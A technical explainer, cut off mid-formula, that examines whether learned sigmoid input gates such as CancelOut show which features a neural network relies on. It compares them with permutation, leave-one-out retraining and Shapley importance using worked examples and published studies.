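# Sigmoid Gates for Feature Selection in Neural Networks, and Whether They Show Which Inputs a Model Relies On

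## What a sigmoid gate on an input does, and why it is read as importance

A sigmoid gate is a number between 0 and 1 by which a neural network multiplies one of its inputs before doing anything else with it. The network learns this number during training, along with its other parameters. Researchers in medicine, physics, hydrology and other fields put a gate on every input, train the network once, and report the gate values as a ranking of how much each input matters.

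### Features and feature selection

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a patient's age, a pixel or the total power of a signal. Feature selection means choosing which features to keep. Chakraborty and Pal (2008), in *Selecting Useful Groups of Features in a Connectionist Framework*, give the usual practical reasons for it. A classifier with fewer features can be faster and simpler, and also more accurate, because some features make it perform worse. If the features come from physical sensors, as in automated weld inspection, dropping a sensor also saves money. Sun, Meng and Wen (2026), in *MAFS*, run simulations with 100,000 features and only 2,000 samples, which is roughly what someone looking for disease genes has to work with. People doing such a search often want the list of selected features more than the predictions.

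Chakraborty and Pal also warn that when features are correlated, several different subsets may be equally good. If two thermometers hang on the same wall, a model can use either, so there is no single answer to which one matters.

### The gate

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month, using three features: age, blood pressure, and the last digit of the patient's record number. The last feature is deliberately included as one that doesn't help the prediction. The hospital first rescales each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

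Each unit in the first layer of a neural network multiplies every feature by a separate weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces a probability. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The network is then trained by gradient descent. A program measures the error (the "loss") on cases with known outcomes, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

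A gate adds one more learned number, $w$, for each feature. The first layer no longer receives the feature $x$ but

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma(w)\,x, \qquad \sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Whatever $w$ is, $\sigma(w)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. For a patient whose blood pressure is two typical deviations above average, so that $x = 2$, it works out like this:

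| $w$ | gate $\sigma(w)$ | what the first layer receives | slope of the sigmoid at $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.46 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.96 | 0.018 |

The gate nearly removes the feature at $w = -4$ and leaves it almost unchanged at $w = 4$. No finite $w$ removes the feature entirely, because the gate is never exactly 0.

The sigmoid is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust $w$ together with all the other weights ("joint training"). For one patient, the effect of $w$ on the loss $L$ is

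$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}} \cdot x \cdot \sigma(w)\,(1-\sigma(w)).$$

The first two factors measure whether scaling the feature up would increase or reduce the error. If scaling it up would reduce the average error over the patients, $w$ rises and the gate opens. The last factor is the slope in the table. It is about fourteen times smaller at $w = \pm 4$ than at $w = 0$, so a gate near 0 or 1 moves slowly even when moving it would reduce the error.

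So the gates' starting values can matter, and researchers choose different ones. Chakraborty and Pal, who credit Pal and Chintalapudi with first putting sigmoidal attenuators in a network's input layer, start with the gates nearly shut, so that training has to open the useful ones. *Hierarchical supervised contrastive learning with AP-attention encoding for Wi-Fi fingerprinting indoor localization*, which locates a device indoors from the signal strengths of 520 Wi-Fi access points, starts every gate at $w = 0$. The benchmark study *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) starts at $w = 1$ and trains for 300 passes through the data because the gates take longer to settle than the classifier does on its own. A model can predict well while its gates are still changing, so someone who stops training once the accuracy levels off may be reading gate values that have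 not settled.

### Fixed or computed, sigmoid or softmax

Gates come in several kinds, and their values don't all mean the same thing.

In the hospital example so far, the three gates are fixed after training and are the same for every patient. Suppose $w$ ends up at 4 for age, 1 for blood pressure and −4 for the record digit. The gates are then 0.98, 0.73 and 0.02, and these values rank the features for the whole dataset. The Wi-Fi gates are also fixed.

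An input-computed gate is calculated for each patient rather than stored. A small extra network takes the patient's features and produces three gates. An 80-year-old might get 0.9 for age, 0.2 for blood pressure and 0.1 for the digit, and a 30-year-old 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. Getting a single ranking requires averaging the gates over patients. For these two, the averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which ranks age first even though blood pressure has by far the largest gate for the younger patient.

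The other choice concerns how $w$ turns into a gate. Sigmoid gates are independent: all three can be near 1, or all three near 0. A softmax gate divides a fixed total among the features, by the formula

$$g_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{e^{w_1}+e^{w_2}+e^{w_3}},$$

so the gates always sum to one. With the same values of $w$ as before (4, 1 and −4), the softmax gates are 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003. Blood pressure, at 0.73 under the sigmoid, now looks negligible. And if its $w$ rises from 1 to 4, the sigmoid gate on age stays at 0.98, while the softmax gate on age drops from 0.95 to 0.50 even though nothing about age has changed. A low softmax gate may only mean that some other feature has a high one.

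The two choices are independent. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* tries the same layer of fixed gates with a sigmoid and with a softmax, and gates computed from the inputs can also use either function.

Real designs also blur these categories, sometimes in ways that change what a value near 0 means. In *MorphoNet*, a skin lesion classifier, a small network computes 23 sigmoid values per image, one for each clinical feature, and values near 0 are said to mark irrelevant features. But the model divides the values by their sum and multiplies by 23 before using them, so if all 23 sigmoids came out at 0.1, every feature would enter the classifier at full size. UnicoLab's *GatedFeatureSelection*, a ready-made software layer with input-computed gates, adds a tenth of the original feature back in after gating, so a feature with a gate of 0 still gets through at 10% strength.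 UnicoLab's sample code averages the gates over a test set and prints the "Top 5 most important features", though UnicoLab warns in a list of pitfalls further down that the weights are "relative, not absolute importance".

### Why the reading is attractive

The argument for reading gates as importance sounds plausible. Training opens a gate when more of the feature reduces the error, and it has no lasting tendency to open the gate on the record digit. When training ends, the open gates should therefore belong to the useful features, with wider gates on the more useful ones. The result is also easy to read, with one number from 0 to 1 for each feature.

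Reading a gate's value as importance also requires no extra training. The direct way to find out what a feature contributes is to remove it, retrain the network without it and see how much worse the predictions get. With $d$ features, that takes $d$ further training runs. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, describe this retraining as often the best benchmark for other methods, but infeasible when there are very many features. They instead train the network once and approximate each retrained model by a linear correction to the first. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) is still motivated by the amount of computation that retraining takes.

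Some arithmetic shows the size of the gap. Sun and colleagues timed CancelOut, a layer with one sigmoid gate per input, at 20.2 minutes for 100,000 features and 2,000 samples. Retraining at that pace once per feature, one run after another, would take about 3.8 years. (Speed is all that this timing establishes. In the same simulations the layer's top-ranked features included fewer than 6% of the ones that really determined the outcome.)

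The time retraining takes is a much weaker reason to avoid it when a model has few features. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, had seven features and retrained nine times without each one. These 63 extra runs took about three minutes each on a laptop's graphics card, or a little over three hours in total. Many models with gates have a few dozen features or fewer, and the same check is practical for them if one is willing to wait.

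### Three published uses

*HealthPrism* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for exploring the health of 1,172 children in Hong Kong. Its inputs are 47 background features, such as family income, sleep and school performance (50 numbers after splitting up the categories), and a week of movement data from a wristband. Six networks predict six health indicators, from physical functioning to resilience. Each network computes sigmoid gates from its inputs and multiplies the inputs by them. The system displays the gate values as "personalized feature importance" and averages them when the user wants a ranking for a group.

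Health researchers who tried the system drew conclusions from it. One saw that it ranked school performance and interest high for girls' physical functioning, and exercise habits high for boys'. She concluded that many girls study too much and exercise too little, and that parents should take this seriously. She also had charts showing how a prediction shifts when one feature changes, which don't depend on reading the gates, but the gates determined which ten features she saw first.

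Adding the gates raised the area under the ROC curve (a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1) from 0.797 to 0.840, averaged over the six indicators. This is a decent improvement in prediction, but it does not test the ranking. Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing the gates quantitatively with other interpretation methods as future work.

A more specific reason for doubt is that Jiang and colleagues specify the gate on the background features as a convolution with one input channel, one output channel and a kernel of size 1, followed by a sigmoid. Such a convolution has a single weight $a$ and a single bias $b$, which it applies to all 50 inputs. The gate on input $j$ is therefore $\sigma(a x_j + b)$, which depends on the input's value but not on which feature it is. For any one child, the "importance" ranking would then just order that child's normalised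 values, from high to low if $a$ is positive and from low to high if it is negative. Family income, for example, would count as important because it was high (or because it was low). However, Jiang and colleagues also write that the convolution assigns a weight and bias to each feature, which would take 50 of each, so perhaps the code differs from the stated configuration.

Di Luca, Mascione and colleagues (2021) give a more careful example from particle physics in *Tagging large-radius b-jets from Higgs decays dropping unneeded information*. They wanted to recognise Higgs bosons that decay into two b quarks, using 39 features of the resulting sprays of particles. They modified a CancelOut layer so that the user fixes the number of active features in advance, and training drives that many gates to about 1 and the rest to about 0. They then trained a series of models, allowing more features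 each time. Features that had switched on mostly stayed on as the number grew, and beyond a certain point extra features brought no significant improvement.

Di Luca and colleagues explicitly separate this from using the gates to measure a feature's impact, and only want features switched on or off. That is a much easier claim to defend, since a feature with a gate of about 0 takes practically no part in the calculation, and the performance of the smaller models directly shows the effect of leaving features out. Even so, in their conference poster they advertise that the layer "can rank relative importance among features".

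*Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (Rasiya Koya and Roy, 2025) predicts river flow in 531 US catchments with a model whose variable-selection networks compute a weight for every input from the inputs themselves. Precipitation got the largest weights. Rasiya Koya and Roy take this as a sign that the model has learned something real. The result is reassuring, since the water in rivers comes from rain and snow.

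They also use the weights to judge the quality of the data. The model receives precipitation from three sources, called Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS, and the weights favour Daymet. From this they infer that Daymet may have the more reliable precipitation data and that NLDAS could be the opposite. For solar radiation the weights favour NLDAS, and they draw the reverse conclusion. No prior knowledge is available to check these inferences against. The three sources also record the same rain, so a model might give one more weight for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Retraining without each source in turn would have tested the inference directly, but the experiments they describe don't include this.

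When gate values agree with common sense, as with the rain, that is weak evidence that they measure importance, because the interesting cases are those where common sense doesn't tell us which inputs matter. The intuition that useful features get open gates can also fail badly. When Deshmukh and colleagues compared the feature ranking from their gates with the ranking from retraining, the two were negatively correlated.

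## What it means for a model to rely on an input

A negative correlation between gates and retraining counts against the gates only if retraining measures the right kind of importance. "Importance" can mean at least four things: how much one particular trained model depends on a feature, whether a model needs the information in that feature, how much credit the feature deserves when several features do the same job, and whether the feature had any part in producing the outcome. A feature can be important in one of these senses but not in another, even in a model small enough to work through by hand.

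Suppose the outcome follows the rule

$$y = x_1 + 0.3\,x_3,$$

and the dataset also contains $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$ (somebody entered the same thermometer reading in two columns). All three features have mean 0 and variance 1, and $x_3$ is independent of the other two. Training happens to produce the model

$$f(x) = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.3\,x_3.$$

Since $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, this model makes no errors. It is much less clear how important $x_1$ is to it.

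### Dependence of the trained model

The permutation test leaves the model alone and spoils one feature. One shuffles the column for $x_1$, so that each case receives the value of some other case, and measures how much the loss rises. Leo Breiman introduced the test in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the resulting quantity "model reliance". They mainly define it as a ratio, so that a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. They also allow a difference, which works better here because the model's original loss is 0:

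$$R_j(f) = E\big[L(y, f(x_j', x_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(y, f(x))\big].$$

$L$ is the loss, $x_{-j}$ stands for all features except feature $j$, and $x_j'$ is the value of feature $j$ from another case.

Shuffling $x_1$ changes a prediction by $0.5(x_1' - x_1)$. The squared difference between two independent values with variance 1 is 2 on average, so the squared error rises by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. For $x_3$ it rises by 0.09 × 2 = 0.18. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the general formula for a least-squares linear model, in which the increase is twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature.

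A cruder test sets the feature to a constant, usually its average. The error then rises by 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.09 for $x_3$, half as much as before, so the ranking is unchanged. Completely closing the gate on a standardised feature has the same effect, because the network then receives 0, the feature's average, for every case.

Both tests measure accuracy, but a model's output can depend on a feature that doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose training had also left a weight of 0.1 on the last digit of a record number, rescaled to variance 1. Shuffling the digit would slightly change nearly every prediction, but the average squared error would stay at 0.01. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, build test models of this kind and count a feature as important only if shuffling it raises the loss. Someone worried that a model uses race may care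 instead about whether race changes the output.

Permutation measures how much one particular model relies on a feature, and other models that predict equally well may rely on it more or less. In the example, every model of the form $a x_1 + (1-a) x_2 + 0.3 x_3$ is perfect, and shuffling $x_1$ raises the loss by $2a^2$, which is 0 if $a = 0$, 2 if $a = 1$ and 18 if $a = 3$. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type whose loss is close to that of a reference model. If even the highest value is small, one can drop the feature with little increase in loss. If the lowest value is large, every good model of that type relies heavily on the feature.

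They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary reoffending risk score whose workings they couldn't inspect, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. When they wrote, computing the range for neural networks was still an open problem.

### Shuffling and impossible inputs

Shuffling has a more serious weakness when features are correlated. In the original data $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, but after shuffling they almost never are. This doesn't matter for a linear formula, but a neural network has had no training data where they differ, so its predictions there are more or less arbitrary. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women, and the test then counts the model's errors on both.

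They demonstrate the effect with simulated data. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, with a coefficient of 1 for features 1 to 5 and 1.2 for feature 9. When the features are independent, shuffling ranks them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling makes them look more important than features 3, 4 and 5 in the forests and networks, and often more important than feature 9. The ranking stays correct for linear models, so the error requires both correlated features and a flexible model. In a simpler simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of the same kind and found that predictions varied much more between networks in regions far from the data.

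The distortion can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predicted Boston house values with a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. It explained about 92% of the variance in value among houses outside the training data (an R² of about 0.92). Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, gave an importance of about 220. The variance of house values is about 84, so the regression with this feature shuffled did far worse than guessing the average every time.

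Borgonovo and colleagues then restricted the shuffling by predicting each feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the range of the data. The importance of the zoning feature fell from 220 to 0.72. Unrestricted shuffling distorted the importances less for a neural network on the same data, though the importance of highway access was still about four times as high as under restricted shuffling.

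The restriction is sensible, but it changes what importance measures to how much the model depends on information in $x_1$ that the other features don't contain. In the duplicated-feature example, $x_2$ predicts $x_1$ perfectly, so restricted shuffling leaves $x_1$ unchanged. Its importance drops from 0.5 to 0, even though the model still gives it a weight of 0.5. Restricted shuffling also requires a good model of how the features depend on each other, and the choice of method matters a lot. A second restriction that Borgonovo and colleagues tried gave the zoning feature an importance of 54 instead of 0.72.

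### Need for the feature's information

Retraining without the feature avoids impossible inputs altogether. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, "covariate" being a statistician's word for a feature. They train both models, with and without feature $j$, on half of the data. On the other half they calculate, for each case, how much larger the second model's error is, and take the mean or the median. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes the quantity for a general loss, which in the notation used above is

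$$\psi_j = E\big[L(y, f_{-j}(x_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(y, f(x))\big],$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$.

Retraining without $x_1$ doesn't increase the error, because the new model can put the full weight on $x_2$. Retraining without $x_3$ increases the error by 0.09, the variance of the term $0.3x_3$, which the other features can't replace. Retraining therefore ranks $x_3$ above $x_1$, the reverse of the ranking from permutation, which increases the error by 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0.18 for $x_3$.

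Both rankings are correct. Corrupting the $x_1$ column while the old model is still running will harm its predictions more than corrupting $x_3$. But the organisation can stop collecting $x_1$ without losing accuracy if it trains a new model.

Hooker and Mentch derive the source of the difference. For a linear model, retraining without a feature increases the error by approximately the feature's squared coefficient times the variance left in it after predicting it from the others. Since $x_2$ fully predicts $x_1$, no variance is left and the increase is zero whatever the coefficient of $x_1$. With imperfect copies, the increase shrinks gradually as the correlation rises. For the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate the importance that restricted shuffling would measure in the true rule for what is unique to each of features 1 and 2. Raising the correlation between them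 from 0 to 0.9 reduces this importance from 0.167 to 0.033, although their coefficients stay at 1.

Retraining without a feature produces a second model, and Fisher and colleagues argue that comparing two models doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the feature. They prefer the name "algorithm reliance", because the two models share a training procedure. In the example, the model trained without $x_1$ is $x_2 + 0.3x_3$. Shuffling $x_2$ in that model raises the error by 2, four times as much as in the original, so the two models do work differently.

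Leaving out one feature at a time also misses the value of groups. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone does not increase the squared error, but somebody who drops both for that reason raises it by 1, when the total variance of $y$ is only 1.09. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes this objection to LOCO. One can leave out several features together, and Hooker and Mentch recommend doing so for pairs, but thirty features have 435 pairs and more than a billion subsets.

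With independent features these problems mostly disappear. Lei and colleagues generated 200 cases with 500 independent features, only five of which affected the outcome. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, kept 17 features: the five real ones and 12 others. When they retrained without each of the 17 in turn, the increase in error was well above zero for the five real features and close to zero for the other 12. So a selection procedure can keep features that don't improve the predictions.

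### Shared credit

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, split the credit between features that do the same job. Imagine adding the features one at a time in some order and noting how much each addition improves the result. The Shapley value of a feature is its average improvement over all possible orders. If there are $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the result with only the features in the set $S$, this works out as

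$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $j$.

Let $v(S)$ be the variance of $y$ that the best model using only the features in $S$ can explain. In the example, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes before $x_2$ and 0 if it comes after. Each happens in three of the six orders, so $x_1$ gets 0.5. By the same reasoning $x_2$ gets 0.5, and $x_3$ gets 0.09 in any order. The three values add up to 1.09, all of the variance. (The match with the permutation result of 0.5 is a coincidence.)

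These numbers would not lead a reader to discard both copies. But 0.5 isn't the effect of any particular change, since removing $x_1$ has an effect of 0 if $x_2$ is still there and 1 if it isn't.

Sharing can also be awkward in the opposite case, when two features matter only together. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss US lenders, who must state their main reasons for refusing credit. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the short history and the heavy use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use alone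 would have lowered the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain single predictions. Here $v(S)$ is the trained model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The model needs a value for every feature, so the unknown ones must be filled in. Interventional Shapley values take them from other cases regardless of the known features, while conditional Shapley values take them only from cases that match the known features. According to *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), the two give the same results for uncorrelated features and different results for correlated ones.

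The model $x_1 + 0.3x_3$ is equally perfect and ignores $x_2$. When $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ and $x_3 = 1$, it predicts 2.3. The interventional Shapley values are 2 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0.3 for $x_3$. The conditional values are 1, 1 and 0.3, which give the unused $x_2$ as much credit as $x_1$, because anyone who knows $x_2$ also knows $x_1$.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a very similar example to argue that conditional values can mislead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also reports an argument for them, which is that credit for an unused feature can reveal that the model is using a proxy for it. For example, a lender's model might never receive an applicant's race but get much the same information from the address.

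Interventional SHAP values, like shuffling, can be distorted by the model's predictions for impossible inputs. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found a SHAP value of 448 for the property tax rate of a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), because the calculation included predictions as low as −1000.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on whether the application calls for being true to the model or true to the data. Specialists still disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites one group that recommends interventional values for almost all uses and another that recommends conditional values for risk management. Interventional values seem better for finding out which inputs a trained network relies on, since they at least give 0 to a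 feature that the network ignores.

### Known relevance

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features appear in the rule that produced the outcome. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_3$ are relevant in this sense and $x_2$ is not. No analysis of the data could discover this, because the two columns are identical. The results for the original model, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.3x_3$, are as follows:

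| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Rise after setting the feature to its average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Rise after retraining without it | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Appears in the rule | yes | no | yes |

A model may not use a feature that is relevant to the rule, and it may use one that is irrelevant. The model $x_2 + 0.3x_3$ predicts perfectly, but it does not use the relevant feature $x_1$ and depends heavily on the irrelevant $x_2$. A method that ranks $x_2$ first correctly describes what this model uses, even though $x_2$ is not part of the rule. Synthetic benchmarks usually score a method by known relevance, so they can penalise a correct description of a model that has learned something other than the rule.

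### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people.

Suppose a skin cancer classifier has learned to react to the rulers that doctors place next to suspicious moles before photographing them. An explanation that highlights the ruler would look ridiculous, but it would be faithful, and someone could use it to fix the classifier. That makes it far more useful than an explanation that highlights the mole's irregular border, which would convince a dermatologist but be unfaithful.

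People tend to judge an explanation's plausibility by checking it against what they already believe. The large weights that Rasiya Koya and Roy found for precipitation are clearly plausible by this standard. Showing that the weights are also faithful would take different evidence, such as a drop in accuracy after shuffling the precipitation data.

Deshmukh and colleagues judge their gates against retraining and describe them as "plausible but not faithful". They use "plausible" to mean that the rankings were consistent between training runs and fairly similar for sigmoid and softmax gates. "Reproducible" would be a more accurate word, since rankings can be consistent in this way and still not convince a neuroscientist.

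### Criteria of faithfulness that disagree

One might hope to settle such questions by measuring faithfulness directly. But Shanklin and colleagues showed that well-known criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They consider explanations that give each feature a score, and three ways to evaluate them:

- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that actually occurs when one alters the input. Lower is better.
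- Sufficiency is how much output the model loses when one keeps only the top-scoring features. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is how much output the model loses when one removes the top-scoring features. Higher is better.

Their example is a model with four features that are either on or off. The output is 20 when all four are on, and switching off a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They compare three explanations, and count the two highest-scoring features in each as the top features:

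| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly reproduce the effect of each individual feature but do worst on the other two criteria. This is because feature 1 has a large effect when the other three features are on, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1.

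Shanklin and colleagues chose the model's outputs to produce these reversals, so the example proves that reversals can happen but not that they are common. They do cite other work that found such disagreements in practice. They argue that an explanation of this kind makes no definite claim until someone decides how to read it, not that faithfulness is a hopeless idea. A list of two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and either claim can be true without the other. Their analysis covers only tests on a fixed model, without retraining. The duplicated feature suggests that including retraining would add to the disagreement.

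Gate values are ambiguous in the same way. If a network has a gate of 0.98 on age and 0.73 on blood pressure, this could mean that shuffling age would hurt predictions more than shuffling blood pressure, or that retraining without age would hurt them more than retraining without blood pressure. Which meaning matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Rasiya Koya and Roy's comparison of precipitation sources is a claim about the information in each source, so retraining is the natural test. Jiang and colleagues' importance values for an individual child are a claim about the trained model, so the natural test is to change that child's inputs and see how the prediction changes.

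## CancelOut, a layer with one sigmoid gate per input

CancelOut consists only of one fixed sigmoid gate per input, which makes it about the simplest design for asking what a gate value means. Vadim Borisov, Johannes Haug and Gjergji Kasneci, from the University of Tübingen and the German credit bureau SCHUFA, introduced the layer in *CancelOut* (2019). They wanted irrelevant features to end up with a negative $w$, and therefore a gate below 0.5, and useful features to end up with a positive $w$. They support ranking features by their gates with several experiments and a short theorem, which states that the gate values indicate each feature's contribution to the output.

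### The gradient that reaches a gate

With a gate on every feature, unit $k$ of the next layer computes

$$a_k = b_k + \sum_j v_{kj}\,\sigma(w_j)\,x_j,$$

where $v_{kj}$ is a downstream weight and $b_k$ is a constant that the unit learns. Since $w_j$ affects every unit that receives the feature, its gradient for one case adds up the signals from all of them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \sigma(w_j)\,(1-\sigma(w_j))\;x_j \sum_k v_{kj}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}.$$

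The gradient depends on the downstream weights, so a potentially useful feature sends little signal to its gate while those weights are small. The downstream weights have gradients of their own, $\partial L/\partial v_{kj} = \sigma(w_j)\,x_j\,\partial L/\partial a_k$, and substituting these gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (1-\sigma(w_j)) \sum_k v_{kj}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{kj}}.$$

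This also holds for averages over the dataset. Once training has brought the average gradients of the downstream weights to zero, the gate's average gradient is zero too, whatever the gate's value. The prediction error then no longer moves the gate, and even a weak penalty on $w$ can change its value.

Saturation, the slowness of gates near 0 or 1, is a separate problem. Under plain gradient descent, the sigmoid's slope scales both the change in $w$ and the resulting change in the gate, so its effect is squared. The slope is 0.018 at $w = 4$ and 0.197 at $w = 1$, so for the same signal from the units above, a gate at $w = 4$ moves about 124 times less than a gate at $w = 1$.

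Borisov and colleagues trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Adam removes most of the first effect but not the second, so the gate at $w = 4$ is still roughly 11 times slower. At their learning rate of 0.003, a typical step changes $w$ by no more than about 0.003, so going from $w = 4$ to $w = 0$ (a half-open gate) takes more than 1,300 steps. They also used early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out cases stop improving, so the slowest gates may not have settled.

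### Where the gates start

Borisov and colleagues argue against purely random starting values, which could favour some features before training begins. They instead add a constant $\beta$ to a uniform random draw. For the sigmoid, they require $\beta$ to be at least −3, a value at which the gate is 0.047.

The released *CancelOut* code does not randomize the initial values of $w$. The PyTorch version starts every $w$ at 4, so every gate starts at 0.982, and the Keras version starts every $w$ at 1, so every gate starts at 0.731.

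When the gates start almost fully open, the rest of the network can learn from nearly complete data before any feature disappears. But a gate can also stay open on a useless feature, such as the last digit of the record number in the hospital example. Scaling that digit up or down hardly changes the error on average, so its gate tends to stay near 0.982, and the network can ignore the digit by giving it downstream weights near zero. The gate of a useful feature that started at the same value could rise by at most 0.018. Penalties are therefore needed to push the gates down.

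### The loss

The published loss adds two terms to the prediction loss. As Sun and colleagues write it out, with $N$ for the number of features,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} - \lambda_1 \operatorname{var}\!\left(\frac{w}{N}\right) + \lambda_2 \left\lVert \frac{w}{N} \right\rVert_1 .$$

The double bars with subscript 1 denote the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. The user picks $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ between 0 and 1. Borisov and colleagues explain that the variance term should "stimulate diversity" among the weights and the L1 term should make them sparse, and the signs fit this explanation. Training minimises the loss, so the minus sign on the variance term favours higher variance, while a plus sign would make the gates more alike.

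Rewarding variance has an unwelcome side effect. Suppose two features are equally useful, and by chance their parameters have reached 1.1 and 0.9. The variance term pushes the higher one up and the lower one down, and it pushes harder as they separate. The downstream weights can compensate for the change in the gates, so the predictions need not get any worse. The result is a ranking of two features that matter equally. (If the two parameters are exactly equal the push is zero, so the term magnifies differences but doesn't create them.)

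The published loss has no minimum when $\lambda_1$ is above zero. If a single $w$ grows without limit, its gate only approaches 1 and the prediction loss stays finite. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to $w$, but the variance reward grows with its square, so the total loss eventually falls towards minus infinity.

The division by $N$ makes this mostly harmless. Taking the variance as the average squared deviation, the push on $w_j$ from the variance term exceeds the pull from the L1 term only if $w_j$ is further from the average than

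$$\frac{\lambda_2 N^2}{2\lambda_1}.$$

With equal coefficients, this distance is 2 for a model with two features and 50 for a model with ten. Gate parameters don't get 50 away from their average, so with ten features the penalty is in effect almost entirely L1. The variance term matters when the model is very small, when $\lambda_1$ is much larger than $\lambda_2$, or when someone leaves out the division by $N$.

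### An L1 penalty leaves gates half open

The lasso gets its zero coefficients from an L1 penalty. CancelOut applies the same penalty to $w$ instead of to the gate. The penalty pulls $w$ toward zero, but $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so it pulls every gate toward 0.5 instead of closing it. If training has brought the gate on the record digit down to 0.12, at $w = -2$, the L1 term pulls it back up.

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues noticed this when they prepared the benchmark in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* They replaced the L1 norm with the plain sum of the parameters, which keeps falling as the gates close:

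| $w$ | gate | contribution to the L1 norm | contribution to the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4 | −4 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4 | 4 |

The L1 norm penalizes a nearly closed gate as much as a nearly open one. The plain sum pushes every gate towards 0, and a gate stays open only if the prediction loss counteracts this.

EAR-FS, another method with one learned sigmoid gate per feature, deals with the half-open state differently. Sun and colleagues give its penalty as

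$$\frac{\lambda}{\sum_j (g_j - 0.5)^2},$$

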